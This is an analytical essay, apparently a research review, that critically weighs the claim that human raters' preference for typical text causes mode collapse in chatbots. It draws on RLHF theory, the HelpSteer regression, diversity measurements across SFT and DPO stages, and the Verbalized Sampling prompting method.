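The best-known finding they draw on is the mere-exposure effect. In 1968, the psychologist Robert Zajonc showed people nonsense words, invented characters that looked Chinese and photographs of faces, some once or twice and others up to 25 times. People rated items more favourably the more often they had seen them. Research on *processing fluency*, or how easily the mind takes something in, found related effects without repetition, such as people being more likely to believe a statement when its print contrasts strongly with the background.

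The two other findings fit the hypothesis less well. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's 1973 work on the availability heuristic tested how people judge frequency, not what they like. People guessed that more English words begin with K than have K as their third letter, because words that begin with K come to mind more easily. Schema congruity theory is about how well something matches what people expect of its category, and Zhang and colleagues cite it to predict that people accept matching information less critically. But in one of the studies they cite, by Joan Meyers-Levy and Alice Tybout in 1989, people rated new products more highly when they departed moderately from expectations than when they met them. If the same were true of chatbot responses, raters would like a mildly unusual joke best.

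Participants in this research didn't choose between two chatbot answers. Familiarity may also make people like some kinds of text less, since most jokes are less funny the second time. The psychology makes the hypothesis plausible, but the evidence for it has to come from preference data.

### How a small bias could narrow a model's answers

Zhang and colleagues write the reward as

$$r(x,y) = r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x),$$

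where $r_{\mathrm{true}}$ is how well the answer does its job and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. They measure typicality by the probability that a base model gives to the answer, because a base model has learned from an enormous amount of text which wording is usual. The noise term $\epsilon$ depends only on the prompt, so it shifts the score of every answer by the same amount and has no effect on which answer wins.

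Since the ideal RLHF solution multiplies each reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, the typicality term contributes $\exp(\alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\beta)$, which is just $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ to the power $\alpha/\beta$. The solution is therefore

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}\, \exp\!\big(r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y)/\beta\big), \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

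Answers with the same true reward have the same exponential factor, so it cancels among them. This leaves only sharpening with the power $\gamma$, which is 1 when raters are unbiased.

Suppose a base model tells three equally good jokes with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and $\alpha$ is 0.4. The table shows how often the ideal trained model tells each joke.

| β | γ | First joke | Second joke | Third joke | Chance that two answers match |
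|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 50% | 30% | 20% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 63% | 25% | 12% | 47% |
| 0.1 | 5 | 92% | 7% | 1% | 85% |
| 0.05 | 9 | 99% | 1% | 0.03% | 98% |

The raters' bias is the same in every trained row, so the difference between mild narrowing and near-total collapse comes from $\beta$. The bias also has an effect only if the base model already tells some jokes more often than others. If it told all three equally often, no value of $\gamma$ would change the split.

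Real differences in quality can outweigh the bias. At $\beta = 0.1$, the model would tell the second joke as often as the first if the second joke's true reward were about 0.26 higher. With that gap, 56% of unbiased raters would prefer the second joke. Zhang and colleagues accept this, and add that their argument works as long as true rewards are roughly equal.

In theory, typicality bias acts like a lower temperature applied to whole answers. Software applies temperature one token at a time, which can give very different results. Suppose a base model tells a scarecrow joke 40% of the time, always in the same words, and a coffee joke 60% of the time, in ten equally common wordings that all open with the same word. A token-by-token temperature of 0.2 sharpens the choice of opening word and raises the coffee joke to 88%. Typicality bias with $\gamma = 5$ acts on each exact wording, and each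 wording of the coffee joke has a probability of only 6%, so the scarecrow joke ends up with 99.9% of the answers. If the theory is right, typicality bias should favour stock jokes that people always tell in the same words, which is at least consistent with the jokes that ChatGPT repeated in 2023.

According to the paper, the bias "may still drive mode collapse" even under ideal training. Zhang, Yu and colleagues made a stronger claim in a blog post about the work, writing that it "will still lead to mode collapse". The derivation supports only the weaker claim, because whether the bias causes collapse depends on $\beta$, the reference model and how much the answers differ in quality.

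### The test on HelpSteer

To test whether $\alpha$ is positive, Zhang and colleagues used NVIDIA's HelpSteer dataset, in which raters scored answers one at a time on several scales, including correctness and overall helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues treated correctness as the true reward and helpfulness as the reward that training would use. They then paired answers that had the same prompt and the same correctness rating, which gave 6,874 pairs, and checked whether the more typical answer in a pair tended to get the higher helpfulness rating.

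Their regression has the Bradley-Terry form:

$$P(A \text{ rated more helpful than } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-\alpha(\bar\ell_A - \bar\ell_B)\big)},$$

where $\bar\ell$ is the average log-likelihood per token that a base model gives to the answer. With Llama 3.1 405B Base as the measure of typicality, the estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 ± 0.07. With GLM 4.5 Base it was 0.65 ± 0.07. Chance is not a serious explanation for either figure, since both p-values were below $10^{-14}$.

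The effect is moderate. A one-standard-deviation gap in likelihood multiplied the more typical answer's odds of being rated more helpful by 1.42 with Llama and 1.47 with GLM, so that answer won about 59% of the time. Zhang and colleagues describe this as an increase of 17 to 19 percentage points, but that figure compares an answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival with an answer one standard deviation less typical. The advantage over a coin toss is about 9 points. The Decoder's *Verbalized Sampling is a simple prompt technique* greatly overstated the effect when it said that raters "almost always" chose the likelier answer.

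A regression on which answer scored higher also leaves out pairs of answers with the same helpfulness score. Those pairs matter because, in the theory, typicality breaks ties between equally good answers. If raters often gave a familiar and an unfamiliar answer the same score, they didn't break the tie, and omitting those pairs would make the bias look stronger than it is.

### Is the more typical answer simply better?

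Interpreting $\alpha$ as a bias assumes that the two answers are equally good, which equal correctness doesn't ensure. A correct answer can be rambling, badly formatted, full of spelling mistakes or only half relevant, and raters would be right to call it less helpful. Many of those faults would also lower the likelihood a base model assigns to the answer. A positive $\alpha$ could therefore mean that raters dislike bad writing, rather than that they have a bias toward typical text.

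HelpSteer's raters also scored coherence, complexity and verbosity, so Zhang and colleagues could have partly checked this by adding those scores to the regression. Instead, they ran a second regression on all 28,283 pairs, including those with different correctness ratings, and controlled only for the difference in correctness. The estimates of $\alpha$ fell only slightly, to 0.46 and 0.49, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that typicality predicts helpfulness "above and beyond correctness". This reasonably answers the objection that likelihood is merely a stand-in for correctness, but it doesn't control for the other kinds of quality.

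The second regression also offers weak evidence that likelihood tracks quality. The reported odds ratios imply that the likelihood gap had a standard deviation of about 0.6 nats per token in the pairs with equal correctness and about 1.25 in the full set, so answers that differ in correctness seem to differ much more in likelihood too. The figures don't show whether the more correct answers are more likely, and differences in length might produce the same pattern. Still, matching on one coarse rating probably left some differences in quality within the matched pairs.

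Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, summarise earlier findings that the quality of generated text falls at both ends of the likelihood range. The most predictable text is poor, and so is much of the least predictable. In their own experiment, they tried to get less predictable stories from Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter chatbot, without lowering the quality. The methods that made the stories less predictable also damaged some of them, often enough to prevent a clean comparison. A dataset of ordinary model outputs would have the same problem, since some of its unusual answers would be original and others damaged.

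Length is another possible confound. A model has little context for the first words of a text and predicts later words more easily, so longer answers tend to have a higher average likelihood per token. Nik Khah and Bahreini found an extreme case when they scored stories without their prompts. A "story" consisting only of the word "Silence" had 6.2 nats of surprise per token, compared with about 2 for an ordinary base-model story scored with its prompt. Including the prompt removes most of the penalty on short texts, though the model still gains context as an answer goes on.

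*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that human raters have a consistent but modest preference for longer answers. If longer answers are also more predictable per token, some of the apparent typicality bias will be a preference for length. Zhang and colleagues did not control for length. They mention that reward models can be biased towards length and style, but they do not include length bias in their list of limitations.

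Experiments can separate these explanations better than regressions can. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) studied other biases by changing one feature of an answer and keeping the rest the same, for instance by padding a concise answer with redundant phrases. A similar test for typicality would give raters two jokes of the same length and polish, one familiar and one not. It would also cover the kind of writing that the theory is mainly about, where a correctness rating means much less than it does for a chemistry question.

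### From the estimate to the size of the collapse

The value 0.57 shouldn't be put into the formula for $\gamma$, because the regression and the formula measure likelihood differently. Zhang and colleagues don't do this, and claim only that $\alpha$ is positive. If the substitution were valid, $\gamma$ would be 6.7 at $\beta = 0.1$, enough to turn a 50/30/20 split between three jokes into about 97/3/0.2.

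The formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, while the regression used the average per token. For two 200-token answers, a gap of 0.6 nats per token is 120 nats overall. An $\alpha$ of 0.57 on the per-token scale is therefore 0.00285 on the whole-answer scale, which gives a $\gamma$ of 1.03 at $\beta = 0.1$.

Even an exponent that close to 1 matters, because whole-answer probabilities differ so much. In this example it multiplies the odds of the more typical answer by about 30. So if the regression does measure a bias, the bias could noticeably affect long answers, though far less than a $\gamma$ of 6.7 would.

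When answers differ in length, the two measures can rank them differently. Suppose a 100-token answer averages 1 nat of surprise per token and a 200-token answer averages 0.9. The longer answer is more typical by the regression's measure. But its total surprise is 180 nats, compared with 100 for the shorter one, so the shorter answer is more typical by the formula's measure, by a factor of $e^{80}$. A rater's preference for the longer answer is then evidence for typicality bias under the regression's measure but against it under the formula's. Since raters do tend to prefer longer answers, a regression on whole-answer likelihood might not give a positive $\alpha$.

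The value of $\alpha$ also depends on the units of the reward. HelpSteer's raters gave scores on a scale, but the regression used only which response scored higher. Its coefficient is therefore in log-odds, the same units as the rewards from a Bradley-Terry model trained on pairs. A developer who trains a reward model to predict the scores themselves, or rescales the rewards before training, would need a different $\alpha$ for the same raters.

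The formula also uses one model as both the starting point of training and the measure of what raters find typical. Developers normally start preference training from an SFT model, which may favour different responses from the base model. If the base model still measures typicality, the trained model's probabilities are proportional to the SFT model's probabilities multiplied by the base model's probabilities to the power $\alpha/\beta$. For example, if the base model produces two jokes in the ratio 5 to 3, the SFT model produces them in the ratio 3 to 5, and $\alpha/\beta$ is 4, the trained model produces the first joke 82% of the time. The bias would have reversed the SFT model's preference, whereas the formula for $\gamma$ predicts that training would strengthen it.

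### Other datasets and other judges

In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues looked at four more preference datasets. Most of these have no separate correctness ratings, so the test was simpler. They took 2,500 pairs from each and counted how often a base model gave the preferred answer the higher likelihood. They repeated the count with five base models of 4 to 70 billion parameters.

| Dataset | Who judged | How often the preferred answer was the likelier one |
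|---|---|---|
| OpenAI TL;DR (summaries) | People | 51.6–56.4% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 57.5–60.2% |
| HelpSteer2 | People | 56.2–60.8% |
| Skywork Preference | People and models | 58.8–61.7% |

Every figure is above 50%, which is good evidence that the association isn't limited to HelpSteer. But the paper's range of 4 to 12 points above chance overstates the low end. Two of the five figures for TL;DR are less than 3 points above 50%, and with 2,500 pairs the margin of error is about 2 points, so the lowest could be due to chance. The rates also have no control for quality, so they include every case in which raters preferred the more likely answer because it was right.

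TL;DR supplied the human comparisons for Kirk and colleagues' summarisation experiments. Typicality had its weakest association with preference in this dataset, yet RLHF removed most of the variety between summaries of the same post. A small $\beta$ could have magnified a weak bias, but it could also have magnified any other regularity in the raters' choices.

UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4, so they aren't evidence about human raters, but model judges may have a bias of their own. *OffsetBias* (2024) lists a "familiar knowledge bias" among their faults. When an instruction touches on an idiom or a well-known fact, they favour the familiar text over an answer that does exactly what the instruction asks. Nik Khah and Bahreini also cite a study in which model judges gave easily predicted text higher scores than people did. For a chatbot trained on model-made labels, the judge's bias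 matters as much as a human one would, but psychology experiments don't explain it.

Nik Khah and Bahreini tested model judges more directly. They collected 1,389 very short stories from successive checkpoints of OLMo 2 and Zephyr, then had every checkpoint of each family judge 200 pairs of the other family's stories. They estimated how much a judge's choice depended on predictability, holding length constant. The OLMo 2 base model slightly favoured the more predictable story, by a little over 2 percentage points on an average pair, and the Zephyr family's base model showed no such preference. Post-training raised no judge's estimated preference for predictable stories by as much as one point, but with only ten prompts, the study can't rule out an increase of up to 2.7 points on an average pair.

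The judges here were small models, not people, so this doesn't replicate the HelpSteer test. But it shows that very little preference for predictable text can remain when a test controls for length and uses creative writing, as a test of the hypothesis should. Zephyr's developers used UltraFeedback for its DPO stage, so that training favoured the likelier answer in well over half of the pairs. Yet when Zephyr judged stories, it showed either no preference or a preference for the less predictable story. The bias could still have affected Zephyr's writing, because training can change how a model writes without changing how it judges.

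The writing became more predictable during SFT, whereas typicality bias would lead us to expect that change during DPO. Nik Khah and Bahreini measured how surprising each family's stories were to the other family's base model. Compared with stories from Zephyr's base model, surprise per token was 24.9% lower in the SFT model's stories and 24.0% lower in the DPO model's. For OLMo 2, the reductions were 9.2% and 7.0%. If raters' preference for familiar text had strongly influenced DPO, the DPO stories should have been more predictable than the SFT stories, but they were slightly less predictable. These are small models, and average surprise per token does not measure diversity, since a model can tell many different stories in ordinary language or repeat the same odd story.

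Later papers have mostly cited typicality bias without retesting it. Skobelev and colleagues report the association with likelihood and what Zhang and colleagues inferred from it, while *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) calls the bias "a root cause of mode collapse". Zhang and colleagues later softened one of their claims. Their anonymous submission to the ICLR conference called the bias pervasive across "all human preference data", and the later version omits "all". The HelpSteer regression can't establish a cause of mode collapse because it involved no training. Establishing a cause requires training a model on preference data and observing how its answers change.

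## Does typicality bias drive collapse whatever the training algorithm?

Zhang and colleagues call mode collapse "an inherent property of preference data itself" that could persist even with a perfect reward model and a perfect optimiser.

A "perfect" reward model here must mean one that perfectly predicts what raters choose, including their bias, because a model that measured true quality perfectly would not reward familiarity and the bias would vanish. A perfect optimiser is one that reaches the best solution of whatever objective the developer has picked. With these definitions, the claim is that if raters prefer typical text among equally good answers, the ideal RLHF solution is sharper than the reference model. This follows from the formula for $\gamma$, but a sharper model hasn't necessarily collapsed.

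If typicality bias is the main driver, we can test for two effects. Most of the narrowing should occur once training starts using preference data, and the answers that survive should be the ones the base model already favoured.

### The same raters under different objectives

In the HelpSteer regression, an answer one standard deviation more typical than an equally correct one had 1.42 to 1 odds of getting the higher helpfulness rating. The table shows how often the ideal trained model would give the more typical of two good answers that differ by this much, assuming that the preference is pure bias and that the SFT model gives each answer half the time.

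| Training method | Share of the more typical answer |
|---|---|
| RLHF, β = 5 | 52% |
| RLHF, β = 1 | 59% |
| RLHF, β = 0.1 | 97% |
| RLHF, β = 0.05 | 99.9% |
| SFT on the winners of random pairs | 54% |

For the last row, the developer draws pairs of answers at random, asks a rater to pick one from each pair, and trains the model to imitate the chosen answers. Half of the pairs contain the same answer twice, so the bias affects only the other half.

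As with the three jokes in the previous section, the same bias leads to collapse only when $\beta$ is small, so it doesn't cause collapse with every algorithm. A defender could reply that developers usually set $\beta$ at 0.1 or below, but at those settings RLHF and DPO amplify every other small preference too.

Methods that learn from the same pairs can also differ greatly in how badly they fail. *ECHO* (2026) examines a crude kind of collapse, in which a model's vocabulary shrinks during preference training although the model still ranks unseen pairs of answers well. The cause was a shift in the final hidden state, the list of numbers from which a model computes its next-token scores, and this shift was much the same for preferred and rejected answers. A ranking loss only compares the two answers, so it hardly penalises a change they share. The shift can therefore grow until one token scores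 higher than those the base model would have predicted.

Under the same preference pressure, different ranking losses produced very different amounts of this shift. When the researchers excluded the shift from the loss and penalised it separately, they prevented the collapse at up to three times the base training budget. Most settings had only one run, and a model that gets stuck on one token has collapsed more severely than a chatbot that favours one joke. Still, the preference data alone did not determine how far these models collapsed.

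### How much variety disappears before preference training?

Zhang and colleagues' own experiment on poems poses a problem for the strong claim. They used the 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, a family of chatbots built on Meta's Llama 3.1 base models. Tulu 3's developers released a checkpoint from each stage of post-training. Zhang and colleagues scored the poems by mean embedding distance, expressed as a percentage.

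| Checkpoint | Diversity | Share of the total loss | Fall from the previous checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 45.4% | – | – |
| After SFT | 20.8% | 71% | 54% |
| After DPO | 10.8% | 29% | 48% |

About 71% of the diversity loss came before the model was trained on any preference pairs. The last column fits the typicality account better, since it shows that each stage roughly halved the diversity it started with. Typicality bias could explain much of the second halving, but it can't have entered through preference pairs in the first. Zhang and colleagues note the drop at SFT and say that a model needs this stage to follow instructions. They also blame narrowing before preference training on cross-entropy and rigid chat templates, neither of which is typicality bias.

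Other models show a similar pattern. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts from two sizes of Tulu 3 and two of Olmo 3. After SFT, the answers to most prompts already had an average cosine similarity above 0.7, and DPO and RLVR raised the average only modestly. Nearly the same prompts had the most uniform answers after SFT as after the later stages. However, the prompts came from a collection known for producing uniform answers in chatbots, so the results may exaggerate how early the narrowing occurs in general.

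*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites contrary evidence from Liu, in which SFT preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. The training stage at which diversity falls evidently varies with the model and the task, as the studies of summaries, stories and reasoning problems also found.

A model with no preference stage is a cleaner test. Jang and colleagues asked models to draw from simple distributions, such as a fair coin or a 70/30 choice, and measured the total variation distance between the answers and the target (0 is a perfect match and 1 is the worst possible). The chat version of Mistral-7B-v0.3, which its developers describe as supervised fine-tuning without RLHF, had an average distance of 0.45, compared with 0.20 for its base model. In OLMo 2, the distance rose at every stage, from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after RLVR.

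Jang and colleagues also scaled the change that SFT had made to OLMo 2's weights by different amounts and added it to the base model, using the same prompt each time. The full change gave an error of 0.32, and 1.25 times the change gave 0.41. Further training doesn't always make sampling worse, since a Qwen2.5 model trained on trillions of extra tokens of non-instruction text, mostly for coding, sampled slightly better than the original base model.

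### Could typicality have entered through the SFT examples?

A defender of the typicality account can answer that human taste also shapes SFT examples. Someone writing a demonstration may put down the first joke that comes to mind, and a developer filtering examples may keep the familiar ones. If a chatbot wrote the examples, they may carry over any narrowing from its own preference training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced a stock story pattern, with a character called Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data.

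This is a good reason to suspect the data, but it changes the claim. The formula for $\gamma$ describes the RLHF objective and doesn't apply to SFT. The HelpSteer estimate measures how people rate answers, not how they write or select demonstrations. Nobody seems to have measured typicality bias in SFT examples the way Zhang and colleagues measured it in ratings.

A small experiment by Fortier and colleagues suggests that typical examples aren't necessary for collapse either. They fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, which they got by asking Claude for creative, non-generic ones. None of the metaphors covered the five test topics: time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. The fine-tuned model still favored one image for four of the five, to varying degrees. The metaphors were used to teach the model a format, and its tendency to favor certain images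 within that format presumably came from pretraining.

### The trouble with the base model's score

The 71% figure also depends on how fairly a base model can be compared with a chatbot. Some of the base model's variety may be irrelevant content, which Lake and colleagues found that post-training suppresses.

Base models are also very sensitive to wording. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026), base models gave the valid choices about 90% probability when the prompt had a structured ending, but under 10% when it had a plain one. Fortier and colleagues therefore left base models out of their comparison of stages and tested them separately.

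In that separate test, Llama 3.1 8B completed the opening "Here is a metaphor about time: time is" with images ranging from a rubber band to a worm. When the same words followed a cheerful assistant's greeting, "Sure! Happy to help.", 87% of its metaphors compared time to a river. With the same greeting, 85% of the metaphors from the base version of Olmo 3 and 76% from the base version of Qwen3 compared time to a thief.

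So a base model can look varied or collapsed depending on a few words in the prompt. In Tulu 3, DPO removed 10 points of diversity, so SFT would still account for more of the loss unless a fairer prompt brought the base model's score below 30.8%, about two thirds of the reported figure. The river example makes such a drop conceivable, though completing a metaphor gives a model far less room to vary than writing a poem does.

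The base model's score is even harder to interpret when it measures wording. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) reports that ten answers from the Qwen3-14B base model fell into 9.3 groups on average, against 3.6 for the chat version, and concludes that alignment caused the difference. But it grouped answers by shared two-word sequences, which reflect wording more than meaning. The questions also came from TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, where more varied answers aren't always better.

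### Are the collapsed answers the base model's favourites?

In Zhang and colleagues' formula, typicality bias only sharpens the base model's probability distribution, so among equally good answers, the one the base model was most likely to give should remain the most likely.

text-davinci-002's fondness for the number 97 doesn't fit this prediction, since its ranking of the numbers looked unrelated to that of either candidate base model. OpenAI had trained that model on top-rated samples rather than with RLHF, but this doesn't rescue the prediction. If raters give top marks more often to more typical answers, filtering keeps the order as well.

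When asked for a random number from 1 to 100, newer chatbots often favour different numbers. The favourite of gpt-4o is 42, and Jang and colleagues found that five other families of chatbots favoured 73, 47, 53, 42 and 1. If these favourites reflected what people in general find familiar, we would expect them to match more often. Each chatbot might still share its favourite with its own base model, but Jang and colleagues did not test this for random numbers.

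Some results look as if training sharpened an existing preference. When Jang and colleagues asked gpt-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, it always answered A. When they swapped the percentages, it switched to B. Zhang and colleagues found that chatbots asked to name a US state kept returning states like California and Texas, which are the two most populous and presumably among the most common in web text.

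Metaphors allow a more direct comparison with a base model, with mixed results. Fortier and colleagues report that the most common metaphor for a topic in Llama 3.1's base model doesn't always remain the most common after fine-tuning or in Meta's finished chatbot. In one of their fine-tuned copies, time was still most often a river and doubt a shadow, but language had changed from a bridge to a map, nostalgia from a time machine to a photograph, and hope from a light to a window. This copy's training set included one deliberately odd metaphor for each topic, such as "Time is a sandwich", and its chatbot-style prompt differed from the base model's. The researchers suspect that base models have several likely metaphors for a topic, and that different prompts or training data bring out different ones.

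These changes don't refute the formula, because it applies to exact wordings, not images. A base model might spread the probability of the "bridge" image over many sentences but put most of the probability of "map" on one. Sharpening would then favour the map sentence even if bridges were more common overall. Because the formula applies to exact wordings, its prediction is also very hard to test on anything longer than a word or a number.

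*Nudging* (2024) looks at single tokens instead. Its experiments checked, at each position in a chatbot's answer, whether the base model would have ranked the same token first. The models included versions of Llama 2, Gemma 2 and OLMo. The more uncertain the base model was, the more often the two disagreed. Simple token-by-token sharpening can't cause these disagreements, because it doesn't change how the tokens are ranked. So post-training seems to do more than exaggerate the base model's first choice when the base model is uncertain between many continuations, which is where variety comes from. This evidence too is only suggestive, because some of the disagreements may only reflect a chatbot's style, and sharpening whole answers can change the top token at a given position.

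Reinforcement learning can make a model's most common answer even more common, as in the example of two equally good jokes with equal rewards. So even if collapsed answers perfectly matched the base model's most common answers, that wouldn't show that raters prefer typical text.

### What the success of Verbalized Sampling proves

Zhang and colleagues also offer a remedy, *Verbalized Sampling*, whose success is probably the main reason their explanation became so well known. It changes only the wording of the prompt, so the model needs no further training. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, rather than one joke.

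They reason that what a model collapses to depends on the prompt. When asked for one joke, a collapsed model returns its most likely joke. When asked for several jokes with their probabilities, it returns its most likely set of jokes, which can reflect the variety the model learned in pretraining.

To test the method on creative writing, they used 100 prompts each for poems, stories and jokes, and collected 30 answers per prompt, five at a time. They also tried asking for a plain list of five answers, without mentioning probabilities. The table gives the average diversity score across models.

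| Task | One answer at a time | Plain list | Verbalized Sampling | Share of the gain that a plain list achieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 | 66% |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 | 59% |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 | 89% |

Verbalized Sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as asking for one answer at a time, with poems of about the same quality. On Tulu 3 after DPO, it kept 66.8% of the base model's diversity, compared with 23.8% for ordinary prompting. This is strong evidence that post-training made one answer the default without erasing the others, which a user can still get by asking differently.

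Most of the gain came from asking for several answers at once. When a model writes five jokes in one reply, the first four are in its context as it writes the fifth, so it can avoid repeating them, which it can't do across separate conversations. The probabilities may still help. When people rated how much two answers differed on a scale from 1 to 4, a plain list barely raised the score for stories (from 2.74 to 2.76), while Verbalized Sampling raised it to 3.06. For jokes, the plain list scored 2.93, almost as high as Verbalized Sampling at 3.01.

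Other researchers have found little benefit from the probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that a prompt asking only for all the answers did about as well as Verbalized Sampling or better. On one set of simple questions with many valid answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the answers within 100 attempts using that prompt, and 77.6% using Zhang and colleagues' original wording. Jang and colleagues got an average error of 0.03 from GPT-4o whether it listed examples or stated probabilities, compared with 0.52 from separate draws.

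The last result also shows a limit of the theory. Zhang and colleagues argue that a list can at best represent equal probabilities, but their proof assumes the list has no repeats. A list with repeats can express a 70/30 split by including A seven times and B three times.

The proof has a bigger gap as an argument about causes, because it never uses the raters' bias, $\alpha$. It assumes a model that has already collapsed completely, so that every prompt has one fixed output. It then shows that this output could list every possible answer with the base model's exact probabilities, and that drawing from the list would reproduce the base model's distribution. The argument works just as well if the collapse came from a small $\beta$, uniform SFT examples or chance during training. The proof also doesn't guarantee that a real model will write such a list, and a list of five jokes leaves out most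 possible jokes.

How well the method works depends on the model's capability. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones. *Sample What You Say* (2026) tested the published prompt on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using 100 target distributions. For 46 of the targets, the model gave every outcome a probability of zero, and for 14 more it listed only invalid outcomes. The method's success or failure mainly shows whether a model can describe a distribution, so it isn't evidence for or against typicality bias.

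Many large models can describe a realistic distribution of answers. Claude 4 Sonnet's stated probabilities for US states, averaged over ten attempts, came close to the states' frequencies in a large pretraining corpus. In *BehaviorBench* (2026), a set of tests on human behaviour, models' stated distributions tended to be closer to the human data than the distributions from repeated sampling. This gap between describing and sampling probably also exists in models whose raters didn't favour familiar text.

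The Tulu 3 experiment directly tests this, though Zhang and colleagues don't present it as a test. Verbalized Sampling scored around 30% for diversity at every stage of post-training. At the SFT checkpoint, before the model had trained on any preference pairs, ordinary prompting scored 20.8%, so Verbalized Sampling raised diversity by nearly half. It therefore works on a loss of diversity that raters' choices between answers did not cause.

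Results from a very different remedy support the same conclusion. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) restores some of the base model's original layers in the finished chatbot. On open-ended questions, this increased diversity in three families of models while keeping the answers accurate, and diversity was highest when the researchers combined the method with Verbalized Sampling. Restoring layers undoes part of what post-training did to the weights, whether the data or the objective was responsible.

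## What happens when the data change and the training method stays the same?

If the data cause mode collapse, models trained by the same methods on different data should lose different amounts of variety. Olmo 3 allows a rough test because its Think and Instruct versions went through the same sequence of training methods with different data. Karouzos and colleagues measured the variety of both versions' outputs after every stage.

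### Two versions of Olmo 3

The study covered 13 checkpoints: the base model, three stages each of Think and Instruct, and six RL-Zero models. The 15 tasks ranged from summaries, programs and mathematics to stories and questions on which people's values differ. For most tasks, Karouzos and colleagues used 500 prompts and sampled 16 answers to each at a temperature of 0.6. They removed Think's written reasoning before scoring, so the scores describe only final answers.

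The table shows how much of the base model's semantic diversity each stage removed or restored, in percentage points averaged over the tasks.

| Version | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the gap at SFT to the source of the examples. Two teacher models wrote all of Think's examples, while Instruct's came from a wider set of sources, including several OpenAI models. On average, Instruct also lost more diversity at SFT than at DPO, although Karouzos and colleagues summarize their results as Think collapsing at SFT and Instruct at DPO. DPO reduced Instruct's diversity more than SFT did on only six of the 15 tasks, including two sets of news summaries and two mathematics tests.

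The averages also hide large differences between tasks. These are the mean embedding distances for five of them:

| Task | Base | Think after SFT | Instruct after SFT | Think, finished | Instruct, finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (XSum) | 0.451 | 0.090 | 0.282 | 0.092 | 0.081 |
| Factual questions (TruthfulQA) | 0.353 | 0.119 | 0.327 | 0.075 | 0.115 |
| Contested opinions (PRISM) | 0.408 | 0.100 | 0.141 | 0.091 | 0.090 |
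| Stories (WritingPrompts) | 0.540 | 0.240 | 0.276 | 0.199 | 0.202 |
| Users' requests (WildBench) | 0.335 | 0.160 | 0.129 | 0.173 | 0.118 |

Changing the data made a large difference on some tasks and hardly any on others. On summaries and factual questions, Instruct kept far more variety through SFT than Think did. On stories and opinions, where variety is most valuable, the two were already close after SFT and were level at the end of training. Karouzos and colleagues write that Think lost more variety at SFT on all 15 tasks, but their own figures show Instruct losing more on WildBench and on IFEval, which tests formatting instructions.

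The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's diversity, largely because training changed them so little. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they answered 50–61% correctly, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. When a GPT model compared stories with the base model's, it chose the RL-Zero models' stories about half the time and Think's and Instruct's 97% of the time. The RL-Zero models' diversity varied with what their reward checked. The first one rewarded for working code kept 88% of the base model's diversity on average. The one rewarded for following formatting instructions kept 99%, but that average was raised by a single code-reading task on which its diversity doubled.

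### Removed errors and lost answers

Diversity can fall because a model makes fewer errors or because it stops giving some good answers. On the six tasks where a program could check the answers, Karouzos and colleagues also measured the distance between only the correct answers when there were at least two.

The table applies this to the finished Instruct model. The last two columns both give the share of the total fall that remains among correct answers. The first is calculated from the averages, and the second is the figure Karouzos and colleagues report.

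| Test | Base, all answers | Base, correct only | Instruct, all answers | Instruct, correct only | Share from the averages | Reported share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (formatting instructions) | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.154 | 0.155 | 91% | 83% |
| MATH (algebra) | 0.146 | 0.119 | 0.057 | 0.057 | 70% | 57–64% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.172 | 0.135 | 0.078 | 0.074 | 65% | 57–64% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 0.291 | 0.196 | 0.069 | 0.058 | 62% | 38% |
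| MATH (geometry) | 0.198 | 0.145 | 0.101 | 0.087 | 60% | 57–64% |
| HumanEval (programs) | 0.411 | 0.123 | 0.093 | 0.091 | 10% | under 10% |

The two sets of shares differ most on MBPP, perhaps because Karouzos and colleagues averaged over prompts or models differently. Going by the averages, most of the lost diversity was real narrowing on five of the six tests.

HumanEval is the exception, but that figure is unreliable. Given 16 attempts at each problem, the base model solved only about 23 of the 164 (14%) at least once. Its correct programs therefore come from a few problems that were easy for it, while Instruct's come from nearly all 164, and the two sets of problems may not allow equally varied solutions.

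A second measure compares the structure of correct programs through their syntax trees, without using an embedding. By this measure, variety on MBPP fell from 0.93 in the base model to 0.69 in Instruct and 0.59 in Think, so the narrowing there doesn't depend on the choice of embedding. On HumanEval, Instruct still showed little sign of narrowing, with the same score as the base model (0.59).

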